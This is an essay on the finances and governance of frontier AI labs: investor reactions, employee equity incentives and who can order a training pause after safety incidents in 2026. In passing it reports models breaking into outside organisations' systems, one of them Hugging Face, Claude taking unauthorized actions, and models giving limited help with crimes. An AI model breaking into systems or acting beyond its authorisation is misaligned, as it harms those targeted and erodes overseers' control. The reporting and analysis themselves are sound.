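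None of these cases is a good test of gambling for resurrection. Meta and OpenAI had plenty of money when their models disappointed, xAI had SpaceX, and Inflection and Adept found partners before they ran out of cash. The rest of OpenAI's round may show more clearly how investors price a weak model. TechCentral.ie reported that some analysts expected the valuation to fall below $1.25 trillion unless markets improved. If investors put in the last few billion dollars at a lower valuation after markets have recovered, GPT-6.2 will be a likely reason.

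## What have investors done after safety failures?

No major investor has publicly cut off a frontier lab over a safety failure. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, usually for a few weeks, and investors kept buying their shares at higher valuations than in the spring. Investors may simply expect caution to cost very little, and the labs' pauses so far have given them little reason to think otherwise. Some critics conclude instead that danger attracts money because it suggests a powerful product.

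### Anthropic's warnings in February and the order in June

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a new model that had given small amounts of help with serious crimes in some tests. The next day it closed a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion, about twice its valuation the previous September. Sci-Tech Today, a minor technology site, relayed the author Ewan Morrison's accusation that the report was a "fear investment pitch", meant to make investors afraid of missing out on a powerful technology.

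The dates don't support the accusation very well. A round of that size takes weeks to negotiate, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in early January that Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. The final valuation of $380 billion reflects the same price, because it includes the $30 billion of new money. Anthropic did raise three times the reported amount, but its annualised revenue had reached $14 billion after growing more than tenfold a year for three years, which would have attracted investors anyway. The report also put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible", which is not an alarming claim. At most, the episode shows that the findings did not put investors off.

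On 24 February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to bind one company while competitors raced ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, notes that Anthropic's valuation then reached $965 billion by late May. It cites a PitchBook calculation that this price made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030, and concludes that a pause would destroy the case for buying the shares. That is plausible for a pause of a year or more, but a company can lose a few weeks and still hit a target four years away.

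Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, helped bring about the 18-day US order of 12 June that took two Anthropic models offline. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a reported way around the models' safeguards, and at least five other companies also raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon therefore acted on a safety concern through the government rather than by withholding money. It also resells Anthropic's models and runs a cloud service that attackers might target, so it may have been acting more as a supplier or possible victim than as a shareholder.

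The order affected models already on sale but not the next training run. It also did no lasting damage to Anthropic's valuation. By the end of September the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, about twice what private investors had accepted in May.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

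On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An investor who wanted to punish OpenAI by moving money to a large lab with a clean record would therefore have had trouble finding one.

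OpenAI first stopped its strongest models from running in any research that let them execute code or reach the internet, then restarted that work piece by piece. On 7 August it decided that a separate model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI paused again for 11 days in September, and at the end of that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

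Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI had promised in calmer times to pause at the Critical level, so that commitment seems to have had some effect. Anthropic had made a similar promise but withdrew it in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

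Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents, suspending its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopping outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September.

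OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave only one figure that outsiders can use to estimate the cost. It estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on computing that needed monitoring, the monitors would cost another $2 billion. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this large expense would recur every year, but a company growing as fast as OpenAI could absorb it.

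Neither lab needed its investors' permission to pause, or more of their money to get through the pause. Losing customers was a more immediate worry. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described two companies competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. Investors need these too, because it is hard to put a price on a lab's caution without being able to predict when it will pause.

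The falling market and OpenAI's reduced revenue figures could by themselves explain the lower price of its autumn funding round, though the cancelled launch may also have made investors more nervous about the round.

### A delay in the prospectus

Anthropic warned shareholders more directly in its public prospectus of 26 October, saying that pausing training for security could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report. The company had recently delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for more than a month on a new frontier model to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the internal numbers that training produces, so anyone who steals them has the model.

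Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue for investors was what misbehaving models meant for the labs' ability to grow. That is a sensible concern for a shareholder. A model that ignores instructions is a danger to the public, and large companies may also hesitate to use it.

But the prospectus also gave investors reasons to relax. thezvi read it closely and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that the company would not slow down substantially unless the whole industry did. On his reading, its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. An investor who agreed with him could take all 94 pages seriously and still expect the next model to arrive roughly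 on time.

Around the time of the filing, some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Reuters figures in 24 Chasa. The safety warnings are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because earlier press reports had already described many of them and investors were also worried about whether spending on AI would pay off. Even Anthropic's disappointing third-quarter revenue explains only a small part of the fall. thezvi estimated from prediction markets that it had lowered the company's value by only about 4%, partly because people already knew Anthropic had been through a rough patch.

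When Anthropic sold shares in November, investors ordered more than $500 billion worth. The company and its selling shareholders had initially offered about $81 billion, roughly a sixth of that.

The orders are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, because a fund that wants $1 billion of shares and expects to receive a sixth of what it asks for has a reason to order $6 billion. The orders also can't show what investors would have paid if the company had been less dangerous. Suppose a fund would have valued the shares at $100 without the warnings, but valued them at $90 after reading them. It would have placed the same order at the offer price of $83 in both cases.

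### What did the share price do?

It is very hard to tell how investors reacted on the two dates in November with the most obvious safety news, even though Anthropic was listed by then and its share price changed every second.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Safety news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at about $97 | — | First day of trading |
| 20 November | Fell 9% | — | Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% |
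| 24 November | Fell below $83 in early trading | Axios report on staff fears | Insider share sales; recent fall in technology shares |
| 27 November | Rose about 11% | — | Index funds due to buy |
| 30 November | Rose 15.9% to $106.45 | Amodei's essay on the training delay | Index funds buying; higher revenue estimate |
| 3 December | Rose 8.3% to $121.04 | — | Nasdaq 100 membership announced |

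On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest internal models were too unsafe to release. The same morning Anthropic's shares were down 5.4% at $82.78, below the offer price for the first time. *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the decline to expensive AI shares, rising interest rates and the cost of data centres, and did not cite the employees' fears. A filing late the previous evening had also shown that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, had each sold over $280 million of shares. The banks that ran the offering had already used their option to take extra shares, which removed one source of support for the price.

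The decline had also started before the report. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that Nvidia, CoreWeave and AMD all fell by more than 10% on 20 November, so Anthropic did better than they did.

Six days later, the shares moved in the opposite direction. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but he called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, adds that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no particular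 incident had prompted the decision.

On the day Anthropic announced that its next model would be late, its shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed 15.9% higher, adding more than $200 billion to the company's value.

### Why an event study can't settle it yet

An event study is the usual way to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. The researcher first predicts the share's return on the day from the market's return:

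expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If it is large compared with the share's usual daily movements, and no other relevant news came out, the news probably caused it.

Researchers normally estimate α and β from several months of earlier trading, but Anthropic had traded for only six days before 30 November. On 20 November, Anthropic fell 9% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%. Ignoring α, a β of 1 would give an abnormal return of −3.7%, which looks like bad news about Anthropic. With a β of 1.7, the abnormal return would be zero, because the market's fall would account for the whole drop. Six days of prices are too few to tell which β is right. The shares had also just moved by 9% and 11% in single days,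 so a 15.9% rise was less unusual than it would be for an older company.

The next requirement is that nothing else important happened that day, but on Monday, 30 November, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. The shares had risen about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). More than half of Monday's rise came after the market opened. That fits index buying better than a reaction to an essay, since index funds tend to trade near the close, though some investors may have taken hours to react to the announcement.

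There was also commercial news. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue could approach $89 billion by December. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but investors who believed them might have seen them as a sign of a very capable model. Bargain hunters may also have pushed the price up. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reported a rebound of about 40% from the previous Wednesday's low, which implies a low of around $74.

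Even the essay contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs for security reasons, and that Claude had made this much faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some investors seem to have concluded from an essay about slowing down that Claude could take business from other software companies. Minute-by-minute prices might separate the effect of the essay from that of the index buying, but not the effect of the delay from that of everything else Amodei announced with it.

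Finally, an event study needs news that investors did not already have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that the six-week delay was the one Anthropic had disclosed in October. This is quite likely, because both announcements concerned pretraining a new frontier model and protecting its weights, although the company could have postponed the same run twice. If Tech Trenches is right, investors had known about most of the delay for five weeks. The right date to study would then be 26 October, but there was no share price on that date.

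The blog concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. The evidence is too weak to support this, because a realistic loss would be too small to detect within a 15.9% gain. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, then at a discount rate of 12% a year, it would reduce the company's value by about 1.3%, or $17 billion for a company worth $1.3 trillion. Even this exaggerates the direct effect, since existing models would keep selling.

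The loss would be larger if rivals used the time to take customers. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks means losing as much progress as Anthropic would have made in twelve weeks in 2025.

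A better study would pool many pauses and incidents at several listed labs so that unrelated news averaged out, but that isn't possible yet. Anthropic is the only listed company focused on frontier AI, and the effect of news about a single model usually can't be separated from everything else that moves Alphabet's or Meta's share price.

### Cruise and Uber

Self-driving cars offer a longer record of what backers do after someone gets hurt. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company about 90% owned by General Motors (GM), seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped operating driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

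GM kept funding Cruise after the crash, but reduced its budget. In June 2024 it put in another $850 million to cover running costs while it reviewed its options. It gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the crash, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save over $1 billion a year.

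GM responded to the commercial harm that followed the safety failure, and compensation was a small part of that harm. Cruise reportedly settled with the injured pedestrian for $8–12 million, about a thousandth of what GM had spent on the company. Losing permission to operate did the real damage. Cruise could earn almost nothing while its cars were off the road, and its main rival, Waymo, kept operating.

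Uber found new investors for its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and never resumed in Arizona. In April 2019, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

By then the investors had a much clearer idea of what the crash would cost. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, and prosecutors had decided a month before the investment was announced that the company was not criminally liable. The unit was also still testing, so it had no paying passengers to lose during the suspension. Toyota and Denso were strategic investors that hoped to build and supply self-driving cars, so they could gain from the technology even if their shares did poorly. The shares probably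 did do poorly, since Uber handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020 in a deal that reportedly valued it at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and financing was much easier in 2019 than in 2023. But the contrast suggests that backers care less about how bad an accident is than about whether the company can keep operating. The closest parallel in frontier AI to Cruise's suspension is the June order against Anthropic. If it had lasted a year instead of 18 days, Anthropic's shareholders might have behaved more like GM.

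GM's delay is also a reason not to conclude too much from the calm among investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December 2026, fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and GM was still funding Cruise at the same point after Cruise's accident.

### Does danger attract money, or is caution cheap?

Signs of danger could make a lab more attractive to investors. Suppose an investor thinks there is an even chance that a lab's next model is outstanding. The lab would be worth $1.5 trillion with an outstanding model and $600 billion with an ordinary one, or $1.05 trillion on average. Suppose also that outstanding models produce alarming test results 60% of the time and ordinary ones 30% of the time. After an alarming result, the chance that the model is outstanding rises to two in three, and the lab's expected value rises to $1.2 trillion. The investor would then pay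 more for the lab than before, even after deducting, say, $50 billion for extra safety work.

This works only if the alarming result reveals something about the model's ability that investors don't already know. By 2026 they could look at a lab's revenue, try its models and read independent tests, so a frightening report should have added little. The type of danger also matters. A model that can find serious security flaws when asked is probably good at programming. One that breaks into a stranger's computer without being asked may be just as capable, but it is harder to sell to customers such as banks.

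OpenAI's experience that autumn fits poorly with the theory that danger is good advertising to investors. The company had disclosed a remarkable break-in, then declared that Astra might have critical hacking ability, and then withheld a model that was better at completing complex tasks than its predecessor. If the theory were right, OpenAI should have raised money easily, but it had to cut its price. Other problems could have outweighed the advertising, though there is no sign that it helped.

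The evidence fits better with investors who expect caution to cost little. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and it released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches points out. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes a hold on the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the hold had caused costly delays, but Anthropic's customers still got major new products that autumn. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make its successors more capable, while asking lawmakers to require everyone to wait about 60 to 90 days.

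Anthropic has made larger sacrifices. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Investors more than doubled Anthropic's valuation during that period, so a four-month delay to one model did not deter them when revenue was growing fast enough.

Outsiders also saw little chance of a serious halt. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its scaling policy. The estimated chance fell from about a third to about 2% by June 2026. Small prediction markets are not very reliable, and this one covered a narrow question, but the low estimate fits the idea that few investors were allowing for a long stop.

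A small minority may have welcomed the slowdown itself. CFi.CN reported that Amodei's safety plans eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. A shareholder could reasonably accept a delay that cost $17 billion if it lowered the chance of losing the whole $1.3 trillion company by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Six weeks of better security might reduce the risk that much, but nobody can measure the effect.

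A longer delay would be harder to justify to shareholders. On the same assumptions, delaying Anthropic's profits by a year would cost about 11% of its value, or roughly $140 billion, not counting any customers lost to rivals. Investors who showed little concern about a six-week delay have not yet had to decide whether they would accept a year-long one.

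## What do founders and employees gain from continuing, and who can stop a run?

A lab's staff, most of whom own part of the company, usually decide whether to continue before any investor can object. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held $232 billion of its equity when it listed. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits. The people who have to respond to a setback can therefore lose a great deal of their own money because of it.

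### How staff turn equity into cash

Labs usually grant equity that vests, meaning employees come to own it in steps by staying at the company. The equity can be restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on the vesting date. It can also be options to buy shares, usually at the price on the day of the grant.

Employees at a private company can't easily sell even vested shares. They often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy employees' shares at a set price, usually close to the price in the latest funding round. If a disappointing model lowers the price just before a tender offer, the drop can cost an employee more than a year's salary.

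Anthropic's staff can now sell shares on the stock market, but only at certain times. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days. The founders can't sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

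These rules make it harder to sell on inside information, but staff still have an interest in when bad news comes out. An employee due to sell shares next week does better if the public hears about an alarming test after the sale.

### When equity rewards a gamble

Suppose a lab's shares are worth $80. A cautious plan would raise them to $85 for certain. A risky training run has a 40% chance of raising them to $150 and a 60% chance of cutting them to $20, for an average of $72.

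| What the employee holds | Expected value, cautious plan | Expected value, risky run |
|---|---|---|
| One share | $85 | $72 |
| An old option to buy at $2 | $83 | $70 |
| A new option to buy at $80 | $5 | $28 |

The employee with the new option prefers the risky run because the option is worth nothing at $20 and can't be worth less. The old option's exercise price is so far below the market price that the option behaves almost like a share. Two colleagues with the same number of options can therefore want different things from the next run.

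A setback can strengthen the incentive to gamble. If the share price falls to $40, an option to buy at $80 pays nothing unless the price more than doubles, so its holder is in much the same position as a shareholder in a company that can't cover its debts.

Restricted stock units have no purchase price, so they don't reward risk in this way. But unvested units can still make an employee want a project to continue. If an employee has $3 million of units vesting next year, and stopping a run would create a 30% chance of losing their job before then, stopping would cost them $900,000 on average. Managers of small drug companies had a similar reason to keep weak trials going.

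Anthropic's senior people hold different mixtures of shares and options. Options and restricted stock units make up about 1% of each founder's stake, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but options make up about 98% of chief financial officer Krishna Rao's stake. Rao joined in April 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value, so many of his options probably have a low purchase price and now work much like shares.

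### When equity rewards caution

An employee with most of her wealth in one company may refuse a gamble that a diversified investor would accept. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in her lab's shares and $1 million elsewhere. A risky run has an equal chance of multiplying the share price by 2.2 or wiping it out. The shares gain 10% on average, so an investor with stakes in many companies would favor the run. The researcher would end up with either $23 million or $1 million. Success would roughly double her wealth, while failure would halve it about three and a half times, so she should refuse if each doubling or halving matters equally to her.

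If she first sells $8 million of her shares, the same gamble leaves her with either $13.4 million or $9 million, and she is roughly indifferent to taking it. Selling shares can therefore make someone less worried about the company failing.

Selling can have the opposite effect when the danger is to everyone. Suppose another run would add $1 million to the expected value of the researcher's original shares but would also carry a small risk of a public disaster, and she would pay $100,000 to avoid that risk. She supports the run while she owns all of her shares. Once she has sold 95% of them, the run no longer affects the money she made from those shares. She expects to gain only $50,000 from the rest, so she opposes it.

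### Paying managers partly as lenders

Managers who own only shares may gamble with lenders' money, so one proposal is to make them lenders too. In *Inside Debt* (2011), the economists Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argued for paying managers partly in debt-like claims, such as unsecured pensions and deferred salary, which lose value if the company goes bankrupt.

The indebted lab from earlier owes 100 after its setback. The cautious plan leaves it worth 90, while the risky run has a 20% chance of leaving it worth 250 and otherwise leaves it worth 20. A manager with 1% of the shares expects to receive nothing from the cautious plan and 0.30 from the run. If she also holds 1% of the debt, she expects 0.90 from the cautious plan and 0.66 from the run, so she prefers the cautious plan.

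A bonus for avoiding bankruptcy would not encourage caution here, because the cautious plan leaves the lab 10 short of its debt and only the risky run offers any chance of earning the bonus. Edmans and Liu preferred to give managers debt, because its value also depends on how much is left in a bankruptcy. They did not generally recommend that managers hold the same percentage of the debt as of the equity, because managers also need a reason to work hard, and their effort usually adds most value when the company stays solvent. In the example, a manager with 1% of the shares would need only about 0.56% of the debt to choose the cautious plan.

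The evidence broadly fits the theory. Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack reported in 2007 that large American companies were less likely to default when their chief executives held more debt-like pay. In 2011 Chenyang Wei and Yermack reported that when new rules made companies disclose this pay, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies whose chief executives held a lot of it, as one would expect if investors thought these executives would take fewer risks. But executives who are already cautious may choose larger pensions, so the pay may not cause all of the caution.

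Debt-like pay would do less to prevent harm to outsiders. It gives a manager a reason to keep the lab solvent, but a model can hurt many people without bankrupting the lab.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no seats on it. Staff were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

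Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. The share sale went ahead early in 2024.

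The letter accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for OpenAI's mission and its employees. Staff also stood to lose money if the sale collapsed, but that does not show why any particular person signed.

WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The episode still matters here because the board had clear legal authority and lost anyway. The staff had no votes, but OpenAI would have been worth little without them, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A board that ordered a long and unpopular halt to training could face the same threat of staff leaving.

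### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, so Coxon left without any. Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon's stated reason for quitting was that labs were racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. Coxon also accused OpenAI, a former employer in which Coxon still held equity. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it do so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling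 with our lives*.

Giving up the shares makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as marketing. A vesting date can also affect safety, because a worried employee who wants the money has a reason to stay quiet for two more months. Infobae's *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular* (2026) put Anthropic's rate of regretted departures, meaning losses of people it wanted to keep, at only 1% in the year to September. The low rate could reflect trust in the company, the value of unvested shares or both.

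### The founders' share sales

Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3,378,378 shares at the offer price of $83 on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. Each sale raised about $280 million. The sales were part of the public offering, which closed that day, and not a reaction to the first day of trading. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, reported that the seven co-founders were already offering 23.6 million shares, including these, when the company was marketing the offering at $70–78.

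All seven founders sold the same number of shares. That number equals $250 million divided by $74, the middle of the price range, so each founder was probably aiming to raise $250 million. Neither Amodei gave a public reason in the reported filings.

Each sibling sold only about 1.4% of their holding, so the sales barely changed what they stand to gain or lose from Anthropic's success. Their pledges to charity will matter more. Infobae valued each sibling's remaining stake at over $21 billion, 80% of which is pledged to charity. Giving shares away reduces a founder's personal gain from a higher share price, but a founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to want the price to rise.

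### Who can order a pause at Anthropic?

Executives can pause a run, and they ordered the pauses in 2026. It is less clear who could force them to pause one, because Anthropic's five classes of shares separate voting power from ownership. The rights below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and staff | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
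| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share gives the founders control of ordinary shareholder votes, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A deadlock among the founders could therefore let outside shareholders decide the result.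 But shareholders vote on directors and proposals, and don't normally approve training runs.

The Class F share keeps its votes no matter how few ordinary shares the founders own. At the listing, they held about 9% of the company. If they give away 80% of that, the seven founders will still control just over half of the general vote with an economic stake of less than 2%. Lichtenberg adds that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

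Amazon and Google can't vote on a pause, but they can complain in private, withhold conditional funding, or go to the government, as Amazon did before the June order.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can force a pause only indirectly. Its trustees own no Anthropic equity and are paid only for their time, Anthropic said when former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If executives refused to stop a dangerous run, the trustees could replace the directors they appoint, and the new board majority could order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would first need to know about the danger, and replacing directors might take too long if the run had only days left.

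The trust's power isn't final either. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, to protect investors. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust in the 2026 structure, and employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This protects the company from reckless trustees, but if the trust tried to stop a run that most staff wanted, the people who could overrule it would own a lot of shares.

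Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. The duty makes a costly pause easier to defend in court, but doesn't require one. Under Delaware law, shareholders with large enough stakes can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, but members of the public who might be harmed can't.

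Anthropic's commitment to pause training, which it dropped in February 2026, was more specific than this duty, but the company had written the commitment itself and was free to withdraw it.

### Who can order a pause at OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct control than Anthropic's trust. Under the October 2025 restructuring, it appoints every director of the operating company and can remove them. Its safety and security committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require safety measures or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

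The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases. Halting a release would be too late if the danger came from using the model inside the company, or from training it with internet access, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The committee might be able to stop a run by imposing a safety requirement the run could not meet, and the Foundation could replace the directors if they resisted. Both routes depend on people willing to use their authority against management, and three of the four directors who last did so lost their seats.

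Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has money at stake. It held about a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake probably worth more than $200 billion at the autumn valuation. It would receive extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's directors don't personally own its shares, so the stake need not affect their judgement, but a long halt would reduce the money available for its charitable work.

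### Does protection from investors remove the pressure to continue?

Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes partly to protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. With these votes in place, shareholders who dislike a pause can't replace the founders, but they can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

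An investor's refusal to buy matters only when a lab needs money. Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash. Leaving other costs aside, that would cover its scheduled computing payments until early 2029 without using any revenue. For the next year or two, its founders could probably order a pause of several months without asking investors for anything. OpenAI was still raising money in December, and most of Amazon's promised investment in it was conditional. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, but it can't make an investor pay early.

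When investors sell shares and the price falls, even a lab with plenty of cash comes under pressure, because its staff own shares too. Suppose a lab promises a researcher 20,000 shares a year, worth $100 each. If a long pause cuts the price to $70, the annual package falls from $2 million to $1.4 million. To make up the difference, the lab must issue more than 8,500 extra shares, which dilutes the stakes of all other shareholders. If it doesn't, a rival that has kept training can offer the researcher more.

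Protecting founders from investors can also make it harder to stop a bad project. After a weak model, outside shareholders may want to spend less while the founders want another attempt, much as cash-rich drug companies kept weak drugs in trials. A founder with cash and a voting majority can ignore shareholders who say a plan isn't working just as easily as those who object to a safety pause.

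## Would changing who is paid first, or who is liable, change the decision?

Investors decide whether to fund a training run partly based on what they would recover if it failed, so changing who is paid first could make some of them refuse to fund a bad run. Often, this would do less than giving a veto to someone who would lose out if the run failed.

### Who would pay for a bad run?

Suppose a lab owes 100 and, after a setback, would have assets worth 60 if it stopped. Another training run would cost 20, which the lab would have to raise from outside. The run has a 35% chance of leaving the lab with assets of 160 and otherwise leaves it with 30. The lab's assets would average 75.5 after the run, or 55.5 after subtracting the cost of the run, so stopping is better by 4.5.

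A new shareholder who got all of the lab's shares for 20 would collect 60 if the run succeeded and nothing if it failed. The shares would be worth 21 on average, so she would invest. A new lender whose loan ranked ahead of the old debt would be even easier to find, because the lab will have at least 30 left whatever happens. This lender would be sure to recover the 20 and would have no reason to ask about the run's prospects.

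| | New investor expects | Old creditors expect | Old shareholders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
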